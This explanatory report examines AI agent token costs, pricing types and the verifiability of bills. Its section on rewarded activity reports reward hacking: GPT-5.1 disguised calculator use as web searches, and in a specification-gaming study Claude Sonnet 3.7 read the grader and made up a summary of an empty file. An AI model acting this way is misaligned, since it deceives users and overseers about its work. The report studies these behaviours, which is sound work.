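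Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by repeating tasks without changing any setting. They had each of eight models attempt all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times, for 16,000 runs in all, and ranked each model's four runs on a task from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files again.

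Comparing runs of the same task controls for task difficulty but not for luck. An agent that starts with the wrong idea about a bug will take longer and is more likely to fail. The result therefore doesn't show that the extra work caused the failures, or that stopping long runs early would make them succeed.

A run's token count is also a poor guide to how hard the task was. Of the bugs that software engineers estimated would take a person under 15 minutes to fix, about 7% took more tokens than the average bug estimated at over an hour. Of the bugs estimated at over an hour, 11% took fewer tokens than the average under-15-minute bug. Token use also depended heavily on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved.

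Models also differed in how many extra tokens they used on tasks they failed. On the 100 tasks that every model failed, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens than on the tasks that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably detect when they are unable to solve a task, so they keep searching and rereading.

### How much identical runs differ

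The thirtyfold difference that Bai and colleagues found between runs of one task was the largest across 500 tasks and eight models. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) supports the lower figure as the typical one. Smékal repeated identical requests to Kimi K3 fifteen times, and the cost typically varied by a factor of 1.34 in either direction. With that much variation, the most expensive of four runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest.

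This makes padding easier to detect than the earlier estimate of 1,600 runs per provider suggests, because that estimate assumed much noisier counts. If two providers repeated the same task and their counts varied as much as Smékal found, about 150 runs from each would be enough to detect a 10% difference. That is feasible in a deliberate test, but a customer who can compare only ordinary work would still have to account for the much larger differences between tasks.

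### The wording of the request

Smékal's main experiment varied how a task was described. It used five SWE-bench Verified bugs, twelve versions of each request, three effort settings and fifteen repeats, for a total of 2,700 runs. The full version of a request took about 675 tokens to set out the problem, examples of correct behaviour, requirements and assumptions. The shortest took about 125 tokens and kept only a heading and a plain prose description of what the user needed.

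The short description raised spending by 29.7%, with no detectable change in how often the agent fixed the bug. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval from 5.1% to 58.7%, and a 95% interval would just include zero. Still, spending rose on all five tasks, by between 13% and 115%. The short description saved 550 tokens in the request, far fewer than the agent used on the extra work that followed.

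Concrete examples seemed to help most. Removing examples of what should happen in a given situation increased the number of turns by 7%, while removing a general statement of the same goals had no measurable effect. At low effort, the model did the least work on four of the five tasks when given the pasted output of the failing test. Wording mattered less at higher effort, where the model reasoned at length regardless.

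When the request contained the finished fix and told the agent not to investigate or verify anything, the run cost 5% to 19% as much as with the full description. Most of the cost therefore came from finding and checking the fix. An engineer who already knows where the fault is can save much of that money by telling the agent, but would then rank lower on a leaderboard of token use than a colleague who got the same fix from a vague request.

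### Fewer tokens, same bill

Experiments with tools that shorten what an agent reads give managers reasons to be careful about rewarding low token counts, even if high counts don't indicate good work.

*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested several token-reduction tools with Claude Code on 103 tasks and measured cost by the actual charges. The most aggressive tool shortened the results of searches and commands before the model saw them. It removed an estimated 38.4% of the tokens in those results, but the average bill went up by 6.8%. The success rate did not change detectably.

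Tool results accounted for only about 3% of the cost, so compressing them could save little. About 80% of the cost came from storing and rereading cached text, mostly standing instructions and tool descriptions that the compressor did not touch. The agents also made up for the missing information with more diagnosis and testing, which cost about four times the slight amount they saved while searching. The runs averaged fewer than five turns, so tool results had little time to accumulate. But in a separate set of long sessions, an earlier version of the compressor raised costs by a similar 6.5%.

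The effect of such a tool can also depend on the harness. A product called Headroom raised costs by 48% in Claude Code. In OpenAI's Codex, it lowered the estimated cost by about 12% but more than tripled the time taken.

Deleting old text in the middle of a run can backfire, because the caching discount stops at the first change in the prompt. If the harness deletes an old tool result, the next call pays full price for everything after it. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, express the condition for a saving as

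RcB > (1 − c)S

Here B is the number of tokens removed, S the number that come after them, R the number of remaining calls and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. Suppose the harness deletes a 1,000-token result that has 5,000 tokens after it, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price. Each later call saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens, but the deletion immediately costs the equivalent of 4,500, so it saves money only if the agent makes more than 45 further calls.

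Yang and colleagues tested a common method that hides all but the ten most recent tool results. It reduced costs by 19% and 25% for two models when cached text had no discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached text was a tenth of the price. Some agents also took more steps to recover what the harness had hidden. None of 33 combinations of method, model and harness was cheaper than leaving the context alone across the whole range of current prices they considered.

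In another experiment, agents that received relevant code at the start made 18% to 34% fewer read and search commands but cost 33% to 42% more, because every later call had to include the added text. The success rate did not measurably improve. Anyone judging these agents by tool calls would have considered the change a success despite the higher cost.

In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, Xu and Wu (2026) shortened "skills", the written instructions that an agent loads for a particular type of task, by up to 54% and tested them on 40 tasks. With a small model, the original skill cost $0.0062 per task and the shortened ones cost between $0.0066 and $0.0075. Skills rewritten by a language model also seemed to lower success, from 42.5% to between 29.2% and 37.5%, although these drops were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With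 a large model, one rewritten skill lowered the cost, but the agent solved fewer tasks, so each success cost about six cents either way.

Tokens are a poor measure of cost, most clearly when comparing models. With the original skill, Xu and Wu's large model used 13% fewer tokens than the small one but cost 6.5 times as much. It also solved 64% of the tasks, compared with 42.5% for the small one, which may well be worth the money. A token target would hide both the higher price and the better result.

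Caching has a large effect in everyday use too. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) covers a deployment of Claude Code that sent 15.3 billion input tokens, 99.3% of which came from the cache. A token total is a poor guide to the bill unless it is broken down into cached input, new input and output.

The same goes for the finding that 18% of output is waste. Output made up 51% of the cost in Smékal's runs and about 10% in those of Weinberger and Hozez, who used different models and prices. Cutting output by 18% would directly save about 9% of the bill in the first case and 2% in the second. The full saving would be larger, because the agent would not have to reread the removed text in later calls and would skip some tool calls.

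### Waste without a reward for activity

Agents in these experiments restated instructions, reread files and retried hopeless commands even though nobody rewarded them for a high count. The same behavior in a company's logs is therefore not evidence that a provider padded the bill or that an employee was trying to climb a ranking. Moonshot makes both Kimi-K3 and Kimi Code CLI, so it could earn money from the calls that its faulty timeout setting forced the model to repeat. But two harnesses that Moonshot did not make had the same Python fault as Kimi Code CLI, so ordinary software errors are a good enough explanation.

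The experiments don't rule out incentives as a cause either. Every model was already trained, and its developer may have used rewards that encourage long answers or extra tool calls. Zeng and colleagues could measure how much Kimi-K3 restated, but couldn't determine why it had learned to do so. The effort settings and harnesses also came from companies that had their own reasons for choosing them. These studies varied the task, the model, the harness and the wording, but not the reward, so they can't show that incentives caused any of the waste.

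## What agents do when activity itself is rewarded

A reward for activity can change what AI agents do even if the agents never receive it. A deployed model gains nothing from a longer run, but it may still pad one out of habit if its developer's scoring rule credited activity during training. An employee or operator who gains from a high count can tell an agent to do more. A firm can also keep whichever agent looks busiest, which raises activity even if every agent behaves as before.

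### Calculator hacking

The clearest case in a released product is OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (November 2025), which sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this calculator hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and class it as reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well in training although the developers did not want it. A calculator may help with a sum, but it does not give the user the evidence from the web that a search is meant to provide.

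A reward for using the browser could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose a scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for calling the browser. A model that answers a simple addition problem directly is right 95% of the time and averages 0.95 points. If it calls the browser first and is right only 90% of the time, it averages 1.00 with the bonus. Training would teach it to make the call even though its answers get worse. A bonus encourages needless calls whenever it exceeds the points lost through lower accuracy.

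Such a rule also rewards a trivial search as much as a useful one. Typing in a sum earns the same bonus as reading three web pages, with less risk of filling the context with irrelevant text. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same question. When all the attempts are correct, their scores differ only in the bonus, so the bonus alone determines what the model learns from that question.

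These numbers are invented. Williams and colleagues do not describe the reward that went wrong or compare GPT-5.1 with a version trained on a corrected reward, so their figures cannot show how much of the behaviour a bonus of a given size produces.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the releases studied. That rate should exceed the 322 cases per 100,000 replies, or about one in 310, that Williams and colleagues recorded for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. Most replies don't involve a browser, so the share of browser calls affected must have been higher.

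The behaviour also persisted beyond the model in which it first appeared. Williams and colleagues measured 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4.

Williams and colleagues look for such behaviour before release by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. An automated audit then searches the new replies for unwanted behaviour. Applied in hindsight to GPT-5.1, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before release. But the same method predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the real rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated set-up and the real product. Developers may therefore miss a habit that depends on the product's real tools if they test the agent with slightly different ones.

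Customers are even less likely to notice, because they see only a browser call and an answer, while the grader that counted these cases could read the model's private reasoning. A log of tool calls would record the calculation as one more use of the browser.

Calculator hacking is evidence that a faulty reward can teach a model pointless activity, and that the model will continue it in conversations that nobody is scoring. It does not show that OpenAI padded its product to earn more. The sample came from ordinary ChatGPT accounts and excluded business accounts and the API, where developers pay by the token. Ordinary users pay a flat fee or nothing, so each needless browser call cost OpenAI money.

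### Habits learned from other flawed scores

Calculator hacking is one behaviour in one family of models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested more widely whether training makes models exploit flawed scores. They define specification gaming as taking an action that scores well but that neither the developer nor the user intended. They built eight settings where a model could do this, including the following.

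| Setting | What earns a good score | How a model can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | An answer in the right format for every task | Invent an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Sales | Reaching the quarterly quota | Log invalid sales |
| Customer service | High ratings from customers | Share the rating link less often with angry customers |
| Coding | Passing every test, including one that is wrong | Write code to satisfy the wrong test |

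The data entry score checks that an answer exists and has the right format, but not whether it is true, so it is close to a count of tasks marked complete. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article but found that the file was empty. It read the scoring code, saw that only the format mattered, and made up a summary.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured the effect of training by comparing four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, a developer had made the later model by training the earlier one with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, mainly mathematics and code with answers that software can check. The later model exploited the scores more often in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The smallest increase came from a pair whose earlier model had already learned from reasoning written by other reasoning models.

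On average, exploitation rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The training included many coding tasks, where the models may have learned to exploit similar flaws. But part of the increase probably reflects greater ability, because some of the earlier models had trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry and may have gotten stuck before they had a chance to cheat.

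All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at both high and low reasoning effort exploited the scores more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Letting the model give up on a task it could not do, or telling it explicitly not to exploit a particular flaw, reduced the exploitation considerably but did not eliminate it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

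None of the settings gave credit for tokens or tool calls, so the study doesn't measure how much padding such credit would cause. It does answer the objection about motive, because the models acted to raise a score even though they received no reward during the tests and nothing they did there could change their training. They did so more often after reinforcement learning.

### An employee told to maximise tokens

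Activity can also rise because the person supervising an agent wants more of it. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played an employee who gave the agent a bug to fix, read each reply, and either accepted the work or asked for more.

The simulated employee had one of two objectives. Token-max is the expected number of tokens the agent uses:

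J_tok = E[T]

Outcome-max is the expected number of verified successes per unit of computing cost:

J_out = E[y] / E[C]

T is the token count, C is the cost, and y is 1 if the fix passes a set of outside tests and 0 if it doesn't. Neither the employee nor the agent could see those tests.

Any extra work improves the score under token-max, but under outcome-max it does so only if it yields more successes per dollar than the work so far. Suppose an agent has solved 50 of 100 tasks for $10, or five per dollar, and another $10 would solve 15 more. The rate would fall to 65 for $20, or 3.25 per dollar, so an agent following outcome-max would stop at 50. Yet each extra task would cost 67 cents, which most firms would pay. Maximising the value of the solved tasks minus their cost, as in the earlier model of the token budget, would avoid this mistake.

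The simulated employees followed instructions in their prompts rather than working out these formulas themselves. The token-max prompt instructed them to keep asking for more edge cases, tests, documentation and explanations, and to "treat more back-and-forth as winning". The outcome-max prompt instructed them to get a correct fix at minimum cost and never to request extras. The experiment used 15 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 14 employee styles and two repeats, for 420 planned runs per objective.

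| | Token-max | Outcome-max |
|---|---|---|
| Success, bugs a person could fix in under 15 minutes | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Success, 15 minutes to an hour | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Success, an hour or more | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Success, all bugs | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Average tokens used by the coding agent | 21,100 | 9,400 |

Token use more than doubled, unsurprisingly, because the employee asked for it in the prompt and the coding agent complied. The agent had no token target of its own. The 11,700 extra tokens per run produced almost no additional success overall, which is the more useful result. The token figures leave out text read from the cache, so they understate how much the agent processed and can't be converted directly into a bill.

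The hard bugs are the exception, and two pairs of runs on one bug in xarray, a Python data library, show why. In one pair, the agent's first fix was correct under both objectives. The outcome-max employee accepted it after 7,696 tokens, while the token-max employee kept requesting checks and used 33,602. In the other pair, both first fixes were wrong. The outcome-max employee approved the faulty fix after 4,456 tokens. The token-max employee asked whether existing code would still work, which led the agent to repair the defect, and that run used 30,901 tokens. Xu and colleagues chose the second pair as a counterexample, so it doesn't show how often further questions lead to a repair.

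Hasty approval explains only part of the gap on hard bugs. The outcome-max runs failed 69 times out of 92, and in 18 of those failures the employee had accepted a wrong fix. Another 40 were runs that stopped when the coding agent reached its 50-turn limit. Only 18 of 93 token-max runs ended at that limit. Xu and colleagues tried a higher limit in a small follow-up, but all four fixes still failed, so the reason for the difference remains unclear. The comparison also covered only five hard bugs, and the gap between matching runs was 16.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from zero to 24.5.

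Most of the extra tokens also did not come from polishing finished work, as far as Xu and colleagues could measure. In matched runs, token-max employees kept working after they had the final correct fix in 19.7% of attempts, compared with 3.5% for outcome-max employees, but only 5.6% of token-max tokens came after that point. This is a low estimate, because an earlier, different fix may also have been correct.

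The contrast was weaker on other kinds of task. On short programming problems, token-max used 5,400 tokens and outcome-max 4,700, with success rates of 87.2% and 87.5%. On school mathematics problems, token-max used almost twice as many tokens as outcome-max and got slightly fewer answers right.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model revise the instructions after each round of tasks. It used the results to rewrite the employee's list of tactics to serve the employee's objective, and the coding agent's list to solve more tasks with fewer tokens. After three rounds, agents under token-max employees used 262,700 tokens per task and solved 55.8%, while those under outcome-max employees used 91,500 and solved 63.0%. The agent's token-saving tactics could not offset an employee who kept asking for more. One tactic the token-max employees learned was to request explanations after accepting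 a solution.

A real employee could easily type the same requests, and it is easy to believe that an agent will do more when asked. The simulation doesn't show whether real employees with a token target would behave like the ones in the prompt.

### Naming the reward without prescribing the behaviour

An agent or simulated employee might also work out for itself that more activity is rewarded. Xu and colleagues tested this with prompts that stated the objective but left out the advice on when to continue or stop. The success rate was 37.5% under both objectives. Token use was 183,400 under token-max and 175,400 under outcome-max, and outcome-max produced 4.5% more successes per token. The 95% interval ran from 31.9% fewer to 62.4% more, so the test can't rule out a large effect in either direction. It also used different models and employee styles from the main experiment, so the change in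 wording may not be the only reason the gap was smaller.

Su's experiment is no more conclusive about activity. It found that describing incentives in a prompt had no detectable effect on success. The message said that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success, so it gave the agent no reason to use more tokens. Average token use rose from 823 to 879 in one comparison and fell from 1,103 to 1,062 in the other. In three of the four types of task, the models already succeeded every time, so the message could not have improved their results.

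Su argues that words like these are a poor test of incentives anyway. A promised bonus that the agent can never spend changes neither what it can do nor what it gets. It can affect behaviour only through the way the model happens to respond to such text. Su proposes instead to change something real, such as the agent's computing budget or permissions, and to measure its "incentive elasticity":

elasticity = percentage change in return ÷ percentage change in the incentive

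The return is the value of verified work divided by the resources used. A team would isolate the effect of one incentive by changing it by, say, 25% on a random selection of tasks and leaving everything else alone.

So far Su has estimated elasticities only in a simulation. The elasticity was 0.53 for expanding the agent's permissions and 0.04 for raising its bonus, and the interval for the bonus estimate included zero. Su wrote the equations that determine how the simulated agent responds to rewards, so these values describe the simulator and not any real model.

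The measure would be better suited to studying padding if it used activity instead of return. Suppose a developer raises the training credit for a tool call by 25% and the trained agent then makes 10% more calls, an elasticity of 0.4. If verified success stays the same, the larger credit has only increased activity. This experiment would directly test whether a reward causes unnecessary work.

### Keeping whoever uses the most

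Selection can raise activity even if no agent learns to do more or is told to. Suppose two agents fix login bugs equally often, one with four tool calls and the other with twelve. A firm that renews the contract of the agent with more recorded activity will keep the one that makes twelve calls.

Xu and colleagues simulated selection among the employees who supervise agents. Two firms each had twelve simulated employees with different working styles, and every employee handled 20 tasks per period. One firm ranked employees by average token use. The other ranked them by verified successes per unit of computing cost, with a small preference for shorter fixes. After each of five periods, each firm replaced its bottom three employees with near-copies of its top three.

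| Average per period | Firm ranking by tokens | Firm ranking by verified results |
|---|---|---|
| Value of verified work | $7,802 | $8,229 |
| Costs | $21,044 | $5,623 |
| Profit or loss | −$13,242 | $2,605 |

In the firm that ranked employees by tokens, those with a better rank tended to deliver less verified value per dollar (a rank correlation of −0.46). In the firm that ranked them by results, they tended to deliver more (0.44). Employees whose style was to give the agent examples or supply missing context disappeared under the token ranking and became more common under the results ranking.

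Selection can't account for the whole difference in profit, because each firm also gave its employees instructions that matched its rule. In the first period, before either firm had replaced anyone, the token firm lost $6,917 and the other made $2,141. By the last period the gap had grown from about $9,100 to $19,600, so nearly half of it was there from the start. The employees also revised their tactics between periods, which may explain part of the growth. Chance may also have contributed, since there was only one simulated firm for each rule.

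The size of the loss depends even more on how Xu and colleagues counted the employees' time. They assumed a wage of $80 an hour and 15 minutes of supervision per task, adjusted upwards for employees whose style used more tokens. Before that adjustment, 240 tasks cost $4,800 in wages. Even at 300,000 tokens a task, the model charges would come to less than $80 per period at the assumed prices. The token firm therefore lost money almost entirely because the simulation assumed that heavy token use takes up employees' time. An employee who leaves agents running overnight would cost the firm far less in wages, though the tokens could become expensive at higher model prices.

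The simulation does not show that real firms select people or agents in this way. But real agents already differ enough for such selection to be possible. Bai and colleagues found large gaps in token use between models, even on tasks that all of them solved. A firm that chose the model with the highest token use would gain nothing on those tasks. Similarly, a provider could compare two versions of its own model and release the one that brought in more revenue per customer. Neither choice would require the model to have a motive. If the bill shows how much each result cost, a buyer who looks at it has a good reason to choose a model that uses fewer tokens.

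## How agents are priced and whether bills can be checked

A provider gains from a busier agent only if it charges more for more activity. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) recorded the public prices of 75 AI products on 16 and 17 September 2026. Of these, 52 came from the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading AI companies. Another 14 were cloud platforms that sell AI services, and Gupta chose the remaining nine for their unusual prices.

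Gupta sorted the prices into seven types. The counts below cover the 29 products from the Forbes list that had visible prices. The last column is not from Gupta and assumes the provider sells each token for more than it costs.

| Type of price | What the customer pays for | Products, of 29 | Effect of extra token use on the provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription with a usage quota | A flat fee that covers a limited amount of use | 16 | Lowers it within the quota, but can raise it beyond |
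| Pure metered usage | Each unit used, billed afterwards | 7 | Raises it |
| Prepaid credits | A balance bought in advance and run down | 2 | Raises it |
| Seat plus usage | A fee per user with an allowance, then a charge for more | 2 | Lowers it within the allowance, raises it beyond |
| Flat fee per seat | A fee per user, with no meter | 1 | Lowers it |
| Outcome | A defined result, such as a resolved query | 1 | Lowers it, unless the extra work produces more results |
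| Credits as capacity | Computing capacity, measured in the provider's own unit | 0 | Raises it |

Subscriptions with a quota made up 55% of the visible prices, and they give the provider mixed incentives. While a subscriber is well below the quota, every extra token costs the provider money, as it would under a flat fee. But a subscriber who reaches the limit may have to buy more usage or move to a more expensive plan, so the provider can earn more if the agent uses up the quota quickly.

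Many quotas are set in credits, a unit the provider defines. Gupta points out that a provider can change how many credits an action uses while keeping the advertised price the same. In the whole sample, 19 products had this type of price, and the price pages for ten of them did not disclose how the quota was structured.

Some agent services charge directly for activity. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several prices from that year. Manus, a general-purpose agent, cost $19 a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks. Firecrawl sold a research service at $9 for 1,000 credits and charged one credit for each web address it analysed. A Firecrawl report based on 40 pages therefore cost twice as much as one based on 20, whether or not the extra pages added anything.

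Gupta's 55% covers only products with public prices, and 23 of the 52 products from the Forbes list have none. The share across all 52 could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those 23 uses a subscription with a quota, to 75%, if all of them do. The companies behind 12 of the 23 ask website visitors to book a demonstration or contact the sales team, so their customers probably negotiate prices in private.

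Gupta also did the main coding alone. A second person re-coded 15 of the 75 products and chose the same type for 8 of the 11 that had visible prices. They disagreed about products that combine several types. When Gupta tried the other defensible codes for such products, the share ranged from 45% to 61%, and subscription with a quota was always the most common type.

Outcome pricing was publicly disclosed only for customer service products. On the Forbes list, only Sierra said it charged this way, and it did not publish its rates. The other three products were Intercom's Fin, Salesforce's Agentforce and Zendesk's AI agents, all from the group with unusual prices. Gupta's explanation is that buyer and seller can both observe a resolved support query, credit it to the agent and write it into a contract. Private deals may go further, since an offer like OpenAI's, which lets some customers pay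 only for completed work, need not appear on a public price page.

### Recent changes at Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Makers of coding tools have been moving towards charging by usage. According to Gupta's timeline, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, introduced usage-based pricing for its Pro plan on 16 June 2025 and added a larger plan called Ultra. The change caused confusion, and the company published a clarification two weeks later. In September 2026, Gupta listed Cursor as selling seats with a usage allowance. The allowance on Ultra was 20 times as large as on Pro.

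In June 2025, GitHub began charging users of Copilot, its coding assistant, for "premium requests" beyond a monthly allowance. In June 2026, according to Chen's *GitHub Copilot Moves to Usage-Based Billing in 2026* (2026), it replaced the request limits with usage-based AI Credits. Business customers got extra credits as a promotion until 31 August. The next day, the credits included with each seat fell from $30 to $19 on the Business plan and from $70 to $39 on the Enterprise plan, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026). The subscription prices stayed the same. Gupta's survey, dated two weeks after the credits fell, still describes Copilot's allowance in premium requests, so at least one of its entries was out of date.

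A limit on requests counts a four-turn fix the same as a forty-turn fix, so GitHub bears the cost of the longer run. Usage-based credits pass that cost to the customer, which gives the customer more reason to save tokens and GitHub less. Default settings also matter more when a task draws on credits, because a customer who never changes them pays for whatever effort level GitHub picks. GitHub (2026) announced on 28 August that Copilot's code review would switch to a "Balanced" effort level by default.

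Anthropic kept its flat subscriptions but tightened their limits in August 2025 by adding weekly caps to its Claude plans. The caps were aimed at heavy users of Claude Code and affected fewer than 5% of subscribers. People on the Max plan could buy more usage at the standard price per token. Anthropic could then make money on heavy users' long runs, which it had previously lost money on.

### Who profits from waste

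Suppose an agent handles 1,000 support conversations a month, each costing the provider $0.20 in tokens, and resolves 600 of them. A change to the agent then raises token use by half but doesn't increase the number of resolutions, so the provider's monthly token costs rise from $200 to $300. The table compares four ways of charging for this work. The $0.99 price per resolution is Intercom's price for Fin, and the other numbers are invented.

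| Price | Customer's bill, before and after | Provider's margin, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cost plus 50% | $300, then $450 | $100, then $150 |
| $500 covering $250 of token costs, then cost plus 50% | $500, then $575 | $300, then $275 |
| $500 flat fee | $500, then $500 | $300, then $200 |
| $0.99 per resolution | $594, then $594 | $394, then $294 |

Only the provider that charges cost plus 50% gains from the waste, earning $50 more for the same job. With a flat fee or a price per resolution, the provider bears the whole $100. Under the quota, the provider pays for the first $50 of waste and then makes 50 cents on each further dollar. If waste pushed its costs above $350, it would earn more than it did with the efficient agent. If the customer had already used up the quota, the provider would profit from the first wasted token.

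A provider paid per resolution may still spend more on tokens, but another $100 pays for itself only if the agent resolves at least 102 more conversations. The provider that charges cost plus 50% earns an extra $50 on those tokens even if the agent resolves no more conversations.

A price with a bad incentive can still be a good deal for the customer, who even after the increase pays less under cost plus 50% than under any other arrangement. Paying per resolution would be cheaper only if token use almost doubled from its original level. The figures exclude the provider's other costs and the chance that a customer whose bill rises by half will leave.

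### The case for charging by usage

Computing costs money, and it is hard to predict how much a task will need. Gupta notes that usage also varies by orders of magnitude between customers. With a flat price, a provider has to make light users subsidize heavy ones, limit the heavy users or lose money on them, which it can avoid by charging for usage.

Usage pricing also makes agents accessible to small buyers. Of the 44 products for which Gupta recorded an entry price, 25 had a free way to start and 13 let customers pay only for what they used. A developer can try an agent on a single bug without a contract or a minimum purchase. Fin also charges per resolution, but it requires at least 50 resolutions a month.

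Buyer and seller don't have to agree on what counts as a result either, which matters for open-ended work. A buyer who asks an agent to investigate whether to enter a new market would struggle to define success in a way both sides could verify, and the most valuable answer might be "no".

Usage pricing also has the advantage of charging customers for waste they cause themselves. In Smékal's experiment, a short description of a bug raised spending by about 30% compared with a full one. Under a flat fee or an outcome price, the provider would pay the extra cost, and the customer would have little reason to write a better request. But usage pricing is a disadvantage when the waste comes from the harness or the default effort level, because customers then pay for waste that the provider controls.

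The main drawback is that the buyer pays for failures. In the example, the 400 unresolved conversations account for $120 of the original $300 bill. The real share could be higher, because in tests by Bai and colleagues, the models used more tokens on the tasks they all failed than on the tasks they all solved.

An outcome price is higher partly because it has to cover the cost of failures too. The two pricing methods also differ in who loses money when the agent gets worse. If the agent resolved only 300 conversations for the original $200 in tokens, a customer paying for usage would still owe $300, or $1.00 per resolution instead of $0.50, and the provider's margin would stay at $100. At a price of $0.99 per resolution, the customer's bill would halve and the provider's margin would fall from $394 to $97, giving the provider a strong reason to fix the agent.

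### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

The cost of running models can fall while token use rises, as Gupta notes. A firm's total bill can then go up even though each token is cheaper, because it depends on three things:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

A firm that keeps moving to the newest model may not see its price per token fall, because it always pays the current price for the best performance available.

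Firms also give models longer jobs. In the earlier example of an agent that resends its context, one call sends 5,000 input tokens and a twenty-turn run sends 290,000, 58 times as many. If the price per token fell tenfold and a firm replaced the single call with the twenty-turn run, its input cost would still be 5.8 times what it was. If repeated text were discounted by 90% as well, the cost would return to about where it started, but the firm might then use the agent on many more tasks.

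Falling costs also affect how much a provider depends on volume. If the token cost of the 1,000 support conversations fell from $200 to $20, the margin of a provider that charges cost plus 50% would fall from $100 to $10. The provider would need ten times as much use to earn what it did before, and it would earn the same whether that use was valuable new work or padding. A provider paid $0.99 per resolution would keep the saving, raising its margin from $394 to $574, until a competitor offered a lower price. Gupta makes a similar point about credits. If the published quota stays the same while computing gets cheaper, the provider can choose whether to pass on the saving.

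### Tokens the customer cannot see

A customer can check a bill by multiplying the reported tokens by the published prices. This catches arithmetic errors, but the token count still comes from the provider.

Reasoning tokens are the hardest part of a bill to verify. Providers often hide a model's reasoning or show only a summary, but charge for all of it as output. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o4-mini solved a word problem. The answer took 326 tokens and the hidden reasoning took 2,624, so the customer could read only 11% of the output they paid for.

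Sun and colleagues found that four OpenAI models produced between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every token of the answer. Those models are now old, but providers still hide reasoning. Of the six models in Zeng and colleagues' 2026 study, only Kimi-K3 exposed all its reasoning.

Providers have legitimate reasons to hide a model's reasoning text. Sun and colleagues note that it is long, often includes false starts, and could help competitors copy the model or attackers get around its safeguards. But a provider could report more reasoning than the model wrote, and the customer would have no text to check the reported amount against.

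Providers of agent services can hide much more. A single request may set off messages between several agents, searches and calls to other models, while the customer sees only the final result and a charge. In a position paper that reports no actual cases, Sun and colleagues warn that a provider could split a job into needlessly small steps, make irrelevant tool calls or bill for calls that never happened. The risk is smaller for customers who run their own harness, because they have a record of what it sent and which tools it ran.

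### The same word as two tokens or four

Even when customers can read all the text, they may not be able to verify the token count. A model builds text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and it can often build the same word in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses "Damascus" as an example. A model might write the word as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would see the same word.

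A provider that charges per token earns more by making the false report, because its computing cost depends on the two tokens the model generated, while its revenue depends on the four tokens the provider reported. This is a simple case of moral hazard, since only the provider sees what the model did. Competition can make this worse, because a dishonest provider could advertise half the usual price per token, report twice as many tokens, and win customers from honest rivals while charging the same amount for each answer.

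Velasco and colleagues proved that only one family of prices removes this motive. The proof applies to prices that add up token by token, as ordinary token prices do. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a provider could report the more expensive one, so every possible split has to cost the same. One possible split is into single characters, so the price of a text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters have the same price, this is pay-per-character pricing.

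Suppose a provider charges four units per token, and a token contains four characters on average. "Damascus" then costs 8 units if the provider splits it into two tokens and 16 if it splits it into four. If the provider instead charges one unit per character, the word costs 8 units however it is split.

A provider could switch from charging per token to charging per character by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. Its average margin would stay about the same, but its profit would vary from one answer to the next. It could lose money on text that takes more tokens per character, as non-English text often does. In a test with a small Llama model, 92.4% of answers remained profitable at an average margin of 20%.

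Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that pay-per-character pricing does not stop a provider from making its model write longer answers. Padding an answer to twice its length roughly doubles both its characters and its tokens. This pricing also would not settle disputes about hidden reasoning, because customers cannot count characters they cannot see. Providers would still have the same incentive to add turns, since an agent that takes twenty turns instead of ten processes more characters.

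Another option is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. An odd split of "Damascus" would then stand out. Velasco and colleagues found that disclosure would reduce overcharging but not eliminate it. They varied how readily the model picks unlikely tokens. For the small Llama model, a provider could still have added up to 11.2% to its token counts under the loosest setting and up to 0.28% under the strictest.

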